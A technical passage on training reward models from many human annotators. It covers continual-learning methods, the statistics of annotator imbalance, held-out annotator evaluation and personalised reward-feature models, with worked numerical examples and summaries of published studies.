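*A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes generative replay, in which a model generates imitations of past experience to use in place of the stored originals. A developer could adapt this by saving a copy of the reward model after Ana's turn and using it to label new pairs as she probably would have. The copy's mistakes would then enter the training data as if they were her preferences. According to the survey, the main bottleneck for replay, whether the data is stored or generated, is keeping the buffer or generator useful over a long series of tasks.

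### Four rounds of retraining

The most detailed comparison of ways to reuse preference data comes from Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They studied overoptimisation, which happens when a policy exploits errors in its reward model, so that its score rises while the quality of its answers falls. One remedy is to collect new preferences on the policy's latest answers and train again. Each round of their experiment had four steps:

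1. The current policy, a language model with 410 million parameters, wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. A reward model with 7 billion parameters played the human labeller and chose between them.
3. A new reward model, with 70 million parameters in the main experiments and 160 million in others, trained on preference data for five epochs.
4. The policy trained against the new reward model for 6,000 steps.

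They ran four rounds and judged each policy by the score the simulated labeller gave its answers. To compare ways of combining the data, they restarted the policy from the same point each round and used only the latest reward model.

Training on all the data collected so far, which came to 4,000 pairs by the fourth round, gave the best policies. A fixed-size sample drawn equally from every round did slightly better than the newest 1,000 pairs alone. The three approaches already ranked in this order in the second round. All three greatly improved on the first round, in which the policy's score fell below zero once it had drifted far from its starting point. Including each instruction exactly once in the fixed-size sample helped only a little.

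Concatenation kept old data and also used four times as much data in the last round, so its advantage can't be attributed to the old data alone. Wolf and colleagues connect this advantage to an earlier finding that larger training sets reduce overoptimisation. The fixed-size sample is a better test of retention because it replaces three quarters of the newest pairs with old ones without changing the total. Its advantage was slight, and the newest-data runs it beat had four random seeds, compared with eight for the others.

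The gap between the small reward model's scores and the simulated labeller's narrowed each round, but the improvement slowed after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Keeping old preference data also didn't correct a policy that had already overoptimised. In runs where each round continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth, even though its reward model was trained on a sample of the data from all rounds.

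We can't tell from these results whether retained data protects one person's preferences from another's. Although the answers changed between rounds, a single simulated labeller judged them all by the same standard, so the labels contained no conflict between people. Each reward model also started from the same base model, so later training couldn't damage what an earlier reward model had learned. If Ana had labelled the first two rounds and Ben the last two, concatenating the data would have been ordinary pooling, and using only the newest data would have excluded Ana's labels.

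### Combining models instead of data

Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping the old reward models instead of the old pairs. An ensemble gives each answer the average of all the models' scores, or the lowest score in a cautious version called worst-case optimisation. Weight averaging merges the models into one by averaging their weights, which avoids running several models at once.

At 70 million parameters, neither averaging scores nor averaging weights clearly beat the latest reward model alone. At 160 million, both kinds of ensemble improved a lot and came close to concatenation by the fourth round. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both are tiny by current standards.

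When the labels come from different people, these methods would make different compromises from pooling. An ensemble of one model trained on Ana's labels and one trained on Ben's would average the two models' score gaps, which gives 0.41 on the cold-medicine question instead of the pooled 0.20. Worst-case optimisation, like MaxMin-RLHF, has the problem that its choice depends on where the developer sets the zero of each person's scores.

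Averaging also weakens preferences that don't conflict. Suppose one toy model trains from zero on Ana's medical pairs and another on Ben's travel pairs. Averaging their weights gives a medical gap of 0.75 and a travel gap of −0.14. Both have the right sign, but replay would reach the correct gaps of 2.20 for Ana and −1.39 for Ben. However, *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025) reports that merging models in sequence combines well with replay, even when the developer reduces the amount of replay.

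### Protecting important weights

Some methods need no old pairs at all once Ana's turn is over. The classic one is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. It estimates how much each weight matters to what the model has learned, then penalises later changes to the important ones:

loss = loss on Ben's pairs + (c / 2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

The sum runs over all the weights. θᵢ is a weight's current value, θᵢ* is its value at the end of Ana's turn, and Fᵢ is its importance, which depends on how much changing it affects the model's predictions on her data. The developer sets c, the strength of the penalty. The penalty is a softer version of freezing the original weights, which Marta and colleagues did with their robot's reward model.

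In the toy model with separate topics, the penalty lets the model learn Ben's travel preferences without changing Ana's medical ones. The travel weight doesn't affect any of Ana's medical pairs, so its importance is zero and the penalty doesn't restrict it. It falls to −2.48, which gives Ben's travel gap of −1.39. The general and medical weights don't change, so Ana's medical gap remains 2.20. A large network may have few weights that matter to only one person, so the penalty is unlikely to separate people's preferences this well.

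When Ana's and Ben's preferences conflict, c acts as another voting weight, but it is poorly calibrated. At c = 1, the penalty is supposed to replace as much of Ana's data as there is of Ben's. Pooling equal amounts gives a gap of 0.20, but the penalty gives −0.30, so the long answer scores higher. EWC replaces Ana's true loss with a parabola that matches its curvature at a gap of 2.20, where the curvature is low. As the gap shrinks, her true loss steepens more than the parabola does, so the penalty understates how badly the model would fit her labels. The short answer scores higher only if c is above about 1.5.

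*CPPO* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024) reports a test on a real reward model, using people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained first on posts about relationships and then, without access to that data, on posts about other topics, such as books, travel and cooking. The paper compares ordinary fine-tuning to fine-tuning with a penalty called memory aware synapses (MAS), which works like EWC but measures a weight's importance by how much the weight affects the network's output.

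| Reward model | Accuracy on relationship posts | Accuracy on other posts |
|---|---|---|
| After relationship posts only | 74.4% | not reported |
| After both, without penalty | 69.7% | 75.0% |
| After both, with MAS penalty | 72.0% | 74.8% |

The penalty roughly halved the forgetting, from 4.7 to 2.4 percentage points, with almost no loss of accuracy on the new topics. The relationship test set had about 45,000 pairs, so sampling error in the test can't explain the difference, though its size might have varied somewhat with a different training run. The split was by topic rather than by annotator, so much of the loss may be interference. A joint model of the same size would have helped test this. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on all the data, which reached 76.2% on relationship posts, but it had about five times as many parameters.

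The *CPPO* method itself applies to the policy. It gives each generated answer two weights, one for learning from its reward and one for preserving its old probability. If the answer's reward and probability are both high, the method raises both weights. If only one is high, it raises the learning weight and lowers the preservation weight, because the answer's probability ought to change. If both are low, it lowers both weights, on the theory that such answers are mostly noise. To preserve an answer, it penalises the squared change in the logarithm of its probability, which requires storing one number per token instead of one for every word in the vocabulary.

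Zhang and colleagues report that *CPPO* outperformed standard continual-learning methods and retraining with the ordinary algorithm. But its derivation assumes that the updated reward model scores answers to old prompts much as the earlier one did, which is a reasonable approximation when forgetting is mild. If Ben had reversed the score on the cold-medicine question, the method would treat the policy's long answers as high-reward and protect them, and it would try to change the short ones.

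### A small memory with fixed targets

*COPR* keeps a little of the old data and uses it as a constraint on later training. It takes a set of answers that people have ranked, and calculates how likely the policy should be to write each one relative to the others:

target share of answer y ∝ (previous policy's probability of y) × e^(A(y) / β)

Here A(y) depends only on the answer's rank, and β sets the strength of the drift penalty, as in DPO. In the 2024 version, A is +0.5 for the better of two answers and −0.5 for the worse. If β = 1 and the policy previously produced both equally often, the target is 73% for the better answer. Training stops raising the better answer's share once it reaches that figure, whereas DPO can keep widening the gap between the two answers in the same few stored pairs each time it trains on them.

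When the next task arrives, *COPR* trains the policy towards the new targets while limiting how far it moves from the old targets on stored examples. The weight on each old task rises while the policy exceeds that task's limit and falls when it doesn't. The 2025 version stores the target values with the examples, so the developer doesn't need to keep old copies of the policy.

The 2024 experiments trained Llama-7B on three tasks in turn: answering questions, summarising Reddit posts and continuing film reviews in a positive tone. Separate models scored its outputs from 0 to 1. In the table, the final score is the average over the three tasks, and forgetting is the average drop in score on earlier tasks. The supervised methods imitate the answers people liked best and don't learn from rejected ones.

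| Method | Old data used | Final score | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training in order | None | 0.720 | 0.043 |
| Supervised training with EWC | None | 0.736 | 0.013 |
| Supervised training with MAS | None | 0.734 | 0.014 |
| DPO with replay | 5% | 0.758 | 0.024 |
| *COPR* | 1% | 0.764 | 0.041 |
| *COPR* | 5% | 0.774 | 0.029 |
| *COPR* | 10% | 0.784 | 0.019 |
| Full retraining with RLHF | All | 0.786 | not reported |

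With 5% of the old data, *COPR* scored higher than DPO with replay but forgot slightly more, so its advantage came from learning the tasks better in the first place. The weight-penalty methods forgot least, but they had also learned less. Removing *COPR*'s constraint lowered the final score from 0.774 to 0.700. Replacing the constraint with plain replay lowered the score only to 0.755, so most of the constraint's benefit came from using the old examples at all.

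A small amount of old data came close to full retraining here, perhaps because the three tasks barely conflict. Learning to write cheerful film reviews needn't change how a model summarises Reddit posts. But on the cold-medicine question, any move from Ana's target towards Ben's would break *COPR*'s limit, so the weight on Ana's examples would keep rising until the policy moved back. With enough training, *COPR* would favour the first person trained on, unlike fine-tuning without old data, which favours the last.

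### Anchoring to the model's own answers

Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *BAPO*, use the model's own earlier answers in place of old human data. They noticed that when DPO tunes a model to one person's taste, it lowers the probability of the rejected answers and also of the answers the model would originally have given. Their method, base-anchored preference optimisation, adds a penalty for the second effect:

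loss = DPO loss + λ × max(0, log(π_ref(y_b | x) / π(y_b | x)))

Here π_ref is the original model, π is the model being trained, and y_b is the original model's answer to prompt x. The penalty is zero when the model being trained is at least as likely as the original to give that answer. In this formula λ is the strength of the penalty rather than the share of new data, and it was 5 in the main experiments.

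The *BAPO* paper compared its method with DPO by fine-tuning Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) separately for each of six styles, including concise, friendly and expert. The original model scored 80.3% on a test of honesty, while the fine-tuned models averaged 76.0% after DPO and 80.6% after BAPO. Harmlessness fell from 89.7% to 87.9% with either method. BAPO also learned the new styles better, ranking the preferred answer higher on 97.8% of held-out pairs, compared with 93.2% for DPO.

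Lee and colleagues protected the original model's general knowledge and behaviour, not an earlier user's preferences. They trained a separate model for each style, rather than one model on several styles in sequence. A developer could try the method in sequence by anchoring Ben's training to answers from the model trained on Ana's preferences. But that would preserve only the answers the policy wrote, and a reward model doesn't write answers. They also acknowledge that an anchor can carry over the original model's biases, and that it hinders training when a user wants something the original answer lacks.

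*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reuses a model's own answers, but stores only those with high rewards. Its analysis predicts that without this filter, the stored answers could be worse than ordinary replay data, which contains correct answers. When people disagree, the filter needs a score that still reflects Ana's preferences, so the developer would have to select the answers before training on Ben's preferences changes the reward model.

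### Preferences that have changed

All these methods assume that the old preferences are worth keeping. If Ana has come to like long answers, her old pairs conflict with her new ones, and replaying the old pairs makes the model fit her less well. Timestamps would help, but a developer can't discard everything old, because most of her other preferences may be unchanged.

*PEARL* (2026) addresses this case of partial change by using prediction errors to decide what to forget. In a test where preferences flipped at a rate of 0.5, a model that never updated got an average reward of 0.541, no better than random choice at 0.542. After ten passes through the data, a simple learner that always chose the option it rated best reached 0.601, and *PEARL* reached 0.641. After a single pass, *PEARL*'s lead was too small to distinguish from chance, so selective forgetting helped clearly only after repeated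 exposure to the new preferences.

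## When does the reward model reflect one person rather than the population?

A reward model can end up representing one person, or one kind of person, if one annotator supplies most of the labels, because an annotator's influence grows with their share of the data. Sequential training may also end with one annotator's labels, so that their preferences replace the earlier ones. Or all the annotators may come from a narrow pool, such as one vendor's available contractors, and the model may then fit that pool well but misrepresent everyone outside it.

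Reweighting the labels can correct for one annotator whose labels dominate the dataset, and shuffling everyone's pairs together removes the effect of training on one person's labels last. Only hiring different people can fix a pool of annotators that is too narrow to represent the population. Collecting more labels from the same annotator helps with none of these problems.

### Why more labels from one person don't help

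Suppose a developer wants to know how often a population prefers short answers to long ones. Each person has a personal rate, the share of comparisons in which they choose the short answer. Ana's is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.2. Let τ² be the variance of these rates across the population. One person's choices also vary from comparison to comparison, so let s² be the variance of a single choice around that person's own rate, averaged over people. If the developer picks m people at random and collects n labels from each, the average of all the labels has

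variance = τ²/m + s²/(mn)

The average of one person's n labels differs from their personal rate by an error with variance s²/n, and personal rates vary around the population's average with variance τ². One person's labels therefore estimate the population's average with variance τ² + s²/n. Averaging over m independent people divides this variance by m, while collecting more labels from the same people reduces only the s²/n term.

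In an example population with an average rate of 0.6, τ² = 0.04 and s² = 0.20, a typical person's rate is about 0.2 above or below the average. The standard error in the table is the typical distance between the estimate and the population's true rate.

| People | Labels from each | Total labels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.205 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.063 |
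| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.008 |

Increasing the number of labels from one person from 100 to 10,000 barely reduces the standard error. Six labels from six different people would also give a standard error of 0.20, so they estimate the population's rate as precisely as 10,000 labels from one person. The population's rate of 0.6 corresponds to a score gap of 0.41 in favour of short answers. An annotator with a rate of 0.8 would give a gap of 1.39, and one with a rate of 0.4 would give a gap of −0.41.

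Here n counts comparisons of one kind, such as short against long answers on many different prompts, rather than repeated judgments of the same pair. A long series of labels from Ana only teaches the model her taste in more detail.

The values of τ² and s² above are made up, but a developer can estimate the real ones by asking some people the same questions twice. The average rate at which a person gives the same answer both times, minus the average rate at which two randomly chosen people give the same answer as each other, equals 2τ². In this population, people would agree with themselves 60% of the time and with each other 52% of the time, so τ² is half of the 0.08 difference, or 0.04.

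Annotators rarely contribute equally. If person j supplies a share wⱼ of N labels, the formula becomes

variance = τ² × Σ wⱼ² + s²/N

Suppose one contractor supplies 5,000 labels and 50 others supply 100 each. The squared shares sum to 0.255, and the standard error is 0.10. The dataset has 51 annotators, but it estimates the population's preferences about as well as one from four people who contributed equally.

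### Testing on people who supplied no labels

Developers usually test a reward model on pairs set aside at random, which can hide this problem completely. Suppose ten people judge the cold-medicine question. Ana supplies 80% of the labels, and the other nine, who all share Ben's tastes, supply the rest. Short answers get 76% of the labels, so the model scores them higher. A random test set contains the same mix of people, so the model's accuracy on it is 76%. But its accuracy is 90% on Ana's labels and 20% on each other person's, an average of 27% across the ten people.

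*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) describes a split of this kind. The researchers made sure that every annotator and every text appeared in the training data, then drew a test set of 5% of all the labels. They note that this links the number of ratings each annotator has in the test and training sets, which their statistical analysis has to account for.

The alternative is to keep some annotators out of training. *Beyond Demographics* (2025), which trains language models to predict how individuals judge a text, compares this annotator split, which tests the model on new people, with an instance split, which tests it on new texts but lets the same annotators appear in both training and test data. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) also splits its data by annotator.

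In both studies, the same text can appear in training and testing when the data is split by annotator. A reward model tested this way would already have been trained on other people's judgments of the exact pair. A developer who wants to know how the model will work for new people with new questions has to hold out both people and questions from training.

How much a test can reveal depends on whom it includes:

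| Test | One person supplies most labels | One person comes last | Narrow pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split of everyone's pairs | Usually hides it | Can reveal it | Hides it |
| Held-out annotators from the same pool | Can reveal it | Can reveal it | Hides it |
| Annotators from outside the pool | Can reveal it | Can reveal it | Can reveal it |

The random split can reveal an order effect because its test pairs come from all the annotators, while the model mostly fits the last annotator it was trained on.

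Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, measured a model's accuracy on examples from annotators who weren't in its training data. They used three datasets of language-understanding questions written by crowdworkers. In one, OpenBookQA, the most productive of 84 workers wrote 24% of the questions. Geva et al. repeatedly picked five workers who had written few examples, trained the language model BERT on everyone else's examples, and tested it on those five workers' examples. For comparison, they also trained and tested BERT on random splits of the same size.

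On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on the random split for all five groups of workers. On MNLI, which has about 400,000 examples from 380 workers, the results ranged from 4.6 points lower to 2.5 points higher. On CommonsenseQA, there were differences in both directions, but repeated runs varied too much to draw a conclusion.

A new worker's questions might simply be harder. To check this for the most productive workers, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of one worker's examples into the training data, replacing the same number of others. If the questions were only harder, training on a few of them shouldn't help much with the rest. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose quickly by 10 to 20 points for each of the five workers. It barely changed on MNLI, which suggests that the differences there came mostly from difficulty. BERT also often correctly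 predicted, from the text alone, which of the productive workers had written a CommonsenseQA question.

Those workers wrote the examples, whereas a preference annotator might only choose between two answers that a language model wrote. The pair then contains none of the annotator's writing style for a reward model to learn, so the losses on OpenBookQA may overstate the risk. But annotators sometimes write the prompts too, as some of InstructGPT's did. If Ana judges answers to her own prompts, a reward model could learn that prompts phrased like hers call for short answers. That would raise its accuracy on a random split without helping it predict anyone else's preferences.

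### InstructGPT's five groups

Ouyang and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on preference data in 2022. They divided InstructGPT's annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time with three random seeds, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of annotators in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy (± 0.4) and those of held-out annotators with 69.6% (± 0.9).

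A loss of 2.8 points is small compared with the losses on OpenBookQA, but all the annotators came from one pool of about 40 contractors. They had all passed a screening test for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and skill at spotting harmful outputs. They also went through the same onboarding, followed the same detailed instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. The test therefore shows only that the reward models generalised to other members of this pool, not how well they fit people who would have failed the screening or had never read the instructions.

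The separate group that Ouyang and colleagues hired without a screening test supplied no training data, but preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the training annotators did. This test evaluated the finished policy rather than the reward model. People also preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, so two people with quite different tastes could easily agree on that comparison. The researchers call the experiment preliminary and ask for more work on broader groups of users and on inputs where people disagree.

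A model can also have high average accuracy but do badly on pairs where people disagree. Suppose everyone agrees on 60% of pairs, and people split 70 to 30 on each of the others. A model that copies one randomly chosen person would match a new person on 83% of all pairs, compared with 88% for a model that always sides with the majority. On the contested pairs alone, the figures are 58% and 70%. Developers should therefore report accuracy on contested pairs separately, which requires several people to judge each test pair.

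### What survives a tenfold imbalance

The difference between shared and contested preferences also matters when one side supplies most of the data. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, trained reward models on the choices of simulated users who had different goals but the same safety rules. In a task called Run, most of the data came from users who wanted a simulated robot to have a speed of 0, while the others wanted a speed of 5, but all wanted it to stay out of restricted areas. In HalfCheetah, the users disagreed about which direction the robot should run but agreed on a speed limit. The majority supplied ten times as much data as the others.

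The reward models still scored safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, but they scored the majority's preferred behaviour too highly compared with the minority's. Chakraborty and colleagues' pooled model had the same problem when conflicting preferences were at a ratio of ten to one.

Lin and Brown prove both halves of this result under the ideal conditions of the Borda theorem. If everyone prefers output a to output b, then anyone who prefers b to some third output also prefers a to that output. So a has a higher Borda score than b, no matter who supplied more of the labels.

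For the contested pairs, they derive a share of the data above which one user's ranking takes over completely:

share > (T − 1) / (N + T)

Here T is the number of outputs, and N is the smallest number of outputs that this user ranks between the two members of any pair on which users disagree.

In the earlier example with five people, three ranked the outputs A, B, C and two ranked them B, C, A. The majority ranks A directly above B and the minority ranks B above A, so N is 0 and the threshold is 2/3. The majority supplied only 60% of the labels, so B won. If the majority supplied 70%, the Borda scores would be 0.70 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.15 for C. The model would then reproduce the majority's whole ranking, although the minority's labels would still affect the gaps between the scores.

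Reaching the threshold guarantees a takeover, but a takeover can also happen below it. N is 0 whenever users disagree at all, because any ranking that differs from the dominant user's reverses at least one pair of outputs that the dominant user ranks next to each other. The threshold is therefore (T − 1) / T, which rises with the number of outputs, T. With 100 outputs it is 99%, so a ratio of ten to one doesn't guarantee a takeover.

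The safety preferences survived in a simulation where Lin and Brown had built in agreement among users, so they may not survive with real people. Their proof assumes a penalty for unsafe behaviour so large that no user would accept any risk for any gain. Real people trade risk against other things. If some of them would accept a small risk to finish a task sooner, users would disagree about that comparison, and each user's share of the data would matter again.

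To see how the imbalance affects behaviour, Lin and Brown trained policies on new tasks, using a weighted sum of the learned reward and each task's own reward. With 90% of the weight on the learned reward, the policies behaved safely on every task but did well only on those that matched the majority's goal. With 10%, they earned high rewards but broke the safety rules on many tasks. So a developer who wants only the shared safety preferences also gets the majority's goal.

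### How much do people have in common?

If people's preferences overlap a lot, a reward model trained on one person will do fairly well on strangers. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the overlap. The researchers collected 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a list of about five things that user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, the language model Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that followed the list and another that deliberately avoided it. The researchers then tested whether reward models given no information about the user scored the first answer higher.

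Without information about the user, the best model in each of the three subject areas was right 72–76% of the time, and Ma and colleagues put the leading models at 70–75%. When they gave Gemini-3-Flash the user's list, it was right 98–99% of the time. They attribute the accuracy without user information to an overlap between what individuals want and what most people want, such as a clear structure and advice that a person can act on. For example, one user with a problem at work wanted the answer to cover communication with a supervisor, which would also be part of good advice by a general standard.

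If a model always got the overlapping pairs right and chose at random on the rest, an accuracy of 75% would mean that half of the pairs overlap. This estimate is probably too high. Human raters gave the rejected answers lower marks for general quality, with average helpfulness scores of 4.30 to 4.55 out of 5, compared with 4.89 to 4.97 for the chosen answers. A reward model could have used this difference to pick the chosen answers without having learned anything about shared preferences.

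The two kinds of answer also differed in style. A simple classifier using only the frequencies of words such as "the" and "of" could tell them apart 61–65% of the time. Ma and colleagues argue that the reward models weren't relying on wording, because paraphrasing every answer changed the accuracy of six models by at most 2.1 points. Gemini-3-Flash may also have had an advantage because it wrote the answers, but the best of the other models still reached 68–75%.

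Information about the user doesn't always help. When Ma and colleagues added ten items from the user's history to the prompt, standard reward models became less accurate. Using a separate model to first turn the history into a list of the user's likely wishes restored the lost accuracy, and often raised it above the level reached without any history.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) describes a test in which a common preference does not help. Each of its 1,097 items has four answers that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Language models wrote a separate prompt for each answer, so that this answer would fit the prompt better than the other three. In an item about armed robbery, for example, the short formal answer is matched with a request for a precise legal definition, and the long casual one with a request for an explanation to teenagers at a community safety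 workshop.

A reward model that ranked the four answers in the same order for every prompt would pick the right one 25% of the time and get 50% of the pairwise comparisons right. The best of the 24 reward models picked the right answer 49.27% of the time, and the highest pairwise accuracy was 69.97%. Reward models can therefore adjust to a preference that the prompt makes clear, but even the best one is wrong about half the time. The adjustment is also sensitive to wording. When Zhou and Li gave the models three paraphrases of each prompt, the model that scored 49.27% produced the same ranking for all three only 16% of the time.

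A reward model given no information about a person can still predict 70–75% of the choices in *Personalized RewardBench*, so a similar score on new annotators isn't evidence that the model represents them. *RMGAP* adds that a model that has learned common preferences can still fail when people's preferences differ, even if they state those preferences. Neither benchmark shows whose labels shaped a reward model, and both rely on text from language models rather than on choices that people made between real answers.

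### Caps, weights and recruitment

In the earlier example, one contractor supplied 5,000 labels and 50 others supplied 100 each. Capping everyone at 100 labels would reduce the standard error from 0.10 to 0.029 but discard almost half of the dataset. Giving each person equal total weight achieves the same standard error and keeps all the data. Weighting is usually the better choice, because the contractor's 4,900 extra labels may cover prompts that nobody else judged. A cap during collection saves the cost of those labels, and the developer can spend the money on more people.

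InstructGPT's developers applied both ideas to the customers who wrote prompts, not to the contractors who judged the answers. They took at most 200 prompts from each customer account and put each account's prompts in only one of the training, validation and test sets.

The contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because pairs from the same ranking are closely related. They instead kept each ranking together and divided its loss by its number of pairs, so that a ranking of nine answers counted as much as a ranking of four. Equal weight per person likewise divides the loss on each annotator's labels by the number of labels they gave.

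Equal weights work less well when some people supplied very few labels, because a single click is a noisy measure of what somebody likes. The weights that minimise the variance of the estimate are proportional to

n / (n + s²/τ²)

where n is the number of labels from that person. In the population above, s²/τ² is 5. Somebody with one label would get a sixth of the maximum weight, somebody with five labels half of it, and somebody with 100 labels 95%. Equal weight is therefore close to the best choice once everyone has supplied a few dozen labels of the same kind. It does give a careless annotator as much influence as a careful one, so the developer still has to check for errors.

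A dataset can also be balanced overall but unbalanced within a topic. If Ana is the only person who judged medical prompts, the reward model learns only her preferences on medicine, however small her weight in the whole dataset. Developers need to count the annotators on each topic and assign prompts so that every topic has several.

When planning the collection, a developer has to choose between more people and more labels from each. If recruiting and training one person costs as much as c labels, the variance for a fixed budget is lowest when each person supplies

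n = √(c × s²/τ²)

labels, if everyone judges a single kind of question. With s²/τ² at 5, this gives about 16 labels if a new person costs as much as 50 labels, and 50 labels if a new person costs as much as 500. If each annotator judges 20 kinds of question, c is divided by 20, because recruiting a person once serves all of them. The best number is then about 4 labels of each kind in the first case and 11 in the second, or roughly 70 and 220 labels per person in total. People who differ more from one another make τ² larger, which favours hiring more of them and asking each for less.

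These calculations all assume that the developer picks people at random from the population, so they don't cover a narrow pool. Suppose people in the pool prefer short answers at an average rate of 0.75, while the population's average is 0.6. With 1,000 people from the pool and 10 labels from each, the standard error is still about 0.008, but the estimate is about 0.15 too high. Testing against held-out annotators from the same pool wouldn't reveal the error, because they would share the bias.

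A developer who knows how the pool differs from the population can give more weight to underrepresented groups, as pollsters do. But this works only if the pool includes enough people from those groups. If five people represent a group that makes up 30% of the population, 30% of the weighted result depends on those five. With a typical standard deviation of 0.2 between people, the estimate for that group has a standard error of at least 0.09. If the pool includes nobody from the group, the developer has no labels to reweight and has to recruit some members.

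The final test should also use people from outside the pool, and enough of them to estimate average accuracy precisely. Suppose a reward model's accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With eight new annotators, the standard error of its average accuracy would be about 3.5 points, even if each judged many pairs. With 100 annotators, it would be about 1 point.

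## Can one model keep its annotators apart?

One model can represent each annotator's preferences separately if the developer recorded who gave each label and the model takes the annotator as an input. It then learns one gap for Ana and another for Ben on the cold-medicine question, so their labels no longer conflict.

Keeping annotators apart only helps if the system also knows who is asking. Suppose Ana and Ben ask equally often. A policy that gives both the same answer can match their choices at most 55% of the time. A policy that gives Ana the short answer and Ben the long one matches them 85% of the time, the average of her 90% and his 80%.

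Adding a personal bonus for each annotator to every score would change nothing, because the bonus cancels out of the gap between two answers' scores. Multiplying every score by one personal number gives the trust model described earlier, which can only treat Ben as Ana's opposite on everything. Training a separate network for each person would avoid both problems, but each network would have to learn what a good answer looks like from one person's labels alone. Most designs therefore share nearly all the weights and give each person a few numbers of their own.

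### Shared features and personal weights

Barreto and colleagues call their version a reward-feature model. It works like this:

1. A shared network reads a prompt x and an output y and returns a list of d numbers, the features φ(x, y).
2. Each annotator h has a list of d weights, w_h, which says how much that person likes or dislikes each feature.
3. The score for that person is the sum of the features multiplied by the matching weights, r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y).
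4. Training uses the usual Bradley–Terry loss on each person's own scores. Every label adjusts both the shared network and the weights of the person who gave it.
5. When a newcomer arrives, the developer freezes the network and fits only a new list of weights to the newcomer's comparisons.

Suppose the network has learned two features, brevity and accuracy. Ana's weights are 2.20 and 3, and Ben's are −1.39 and 3. The short and long answers are equally accurate and differ by 1 in brevity, so the gaps are 2.20 and −1.39, as they should be. If the short answer gets the dose wrong and loses a point of accuracy, Ana's gap falls to −0.80 and Ben's to −4.39, so both now prefer the long answer. With only one feature, the network would be the trust model again, and Ben's dislike of brevity would turn into a dislike of accuracy.

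The network learns features that help predict people's choices, so nobody has to name the features or explain their taste. But a feature needn't correspond to anything a person would recognise. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), who independently proposed the same architecture in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, point out that a developer can mix the features in any reversible way, adjust the weights to match, and get the same scores. We therefore learn little about a person from a large weight on the seventh feature until somebody works out what it measures.

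Fitting the features and the weights together is also unstable, because the best value of each depends on the other, so training can settle on a poor combination. Shenfeld and colleagues start from a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair. They set the initial features and weights using singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the few patterns that best reproduce a table. Ordinary training then refines both, with a penalty that keeps the personal weights small.

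Fitting a new annotator is much easier. With the features frozen, it is a logistic regression with d unknowns, and any minimum that training finds is a global minimum.

### Why a newcomer can't change anyone else's scores

Ana's scores depend only on the shared network and her own weights. Fitting a newcomer changes neither, so her scores stay the same however much the newcomer disagrees with her. For the same reason, the order in which people are added this way has no effect on their scores. In the earlier examples, Ben's training damaged Ana's preferences because it changed weights that both of them used.

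The guarantee covers only people who arrive after the features are frozen. During joint training, Ben's labels change the network that produces Ana's scores, so interference is still possible. If the developer later unfreezes the network to learn a new feature, everyone's scores can change, and earlier people's scores will again need replay or some other protection.

A model with frozen features can't represent a newcomer's preference for a quality those features don't record. Suppose a newcomer, Cara, cares only about whether an answer cites its sources, and the features record only brevity and accuracy. Two answers that match on both features will get the same score under any weights for Cara, even if only one cites its sources. The model therefore predicts a 50% chance that she prefers either one, and a thousand more labels from her wouldn't change that. The model could also learn a preference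 she doesn't have. If the answers with citations in her comparisons also happen to be longer, the fitted weights will favor long answers, and the system will then send her long answers without sources.

The training raters determine which features the network learns. The loss depends only on the scores those raters give, so two raters can teach the network at most two independent features. Even many raters may teach too few. If they all trade brevity against accuracy at the same rate, one feature that blends the two predicts their choices perfectly, but no weight on that feature can fit a newcomer who wants accuracy and hates brevity.

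Barreto and colleagues took a pooled reward model, froze everything except its final layer, and fitted that layer to ten labels from each new rater. The fitted model predicted the new raters' preferences with 62.9% accuracy, compared with 62.6% for the pooled model without any fitting. Using the same ten labels per rater, accuracy was 70.5% when the model's features had been learned from data that identified the raters. A developer who trains without rater identities therefore can't count on personalizing the model afterwards, because the pooled network may not have kept the distinctions that people disagree about.

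### A bound in the number of raters

Barreto and colleagues also prove how closely the loss on the training data tracks the loss over a whole population. Take a model chosen in advance, m raters drawn at random, and n labels from each. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two losses differ by no more than

(1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within / n + V_between))], where g = ln(2 / δ)

The formula assumes losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. V_within is how much the loss varies between comparisons for the same person, averaged over people. V_between is how much the average loss varies between people. Collecting more labels per person reduces only the V_within term, as in the earlier calculation about estimating a population's taste.

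The table uses made-up values of 0.04 for V_within and 0.01 for V_between, with δ at 5%.

| Raters | Labels from each | Total labels | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.149 |
| 20 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.148 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 0.044 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.014 |

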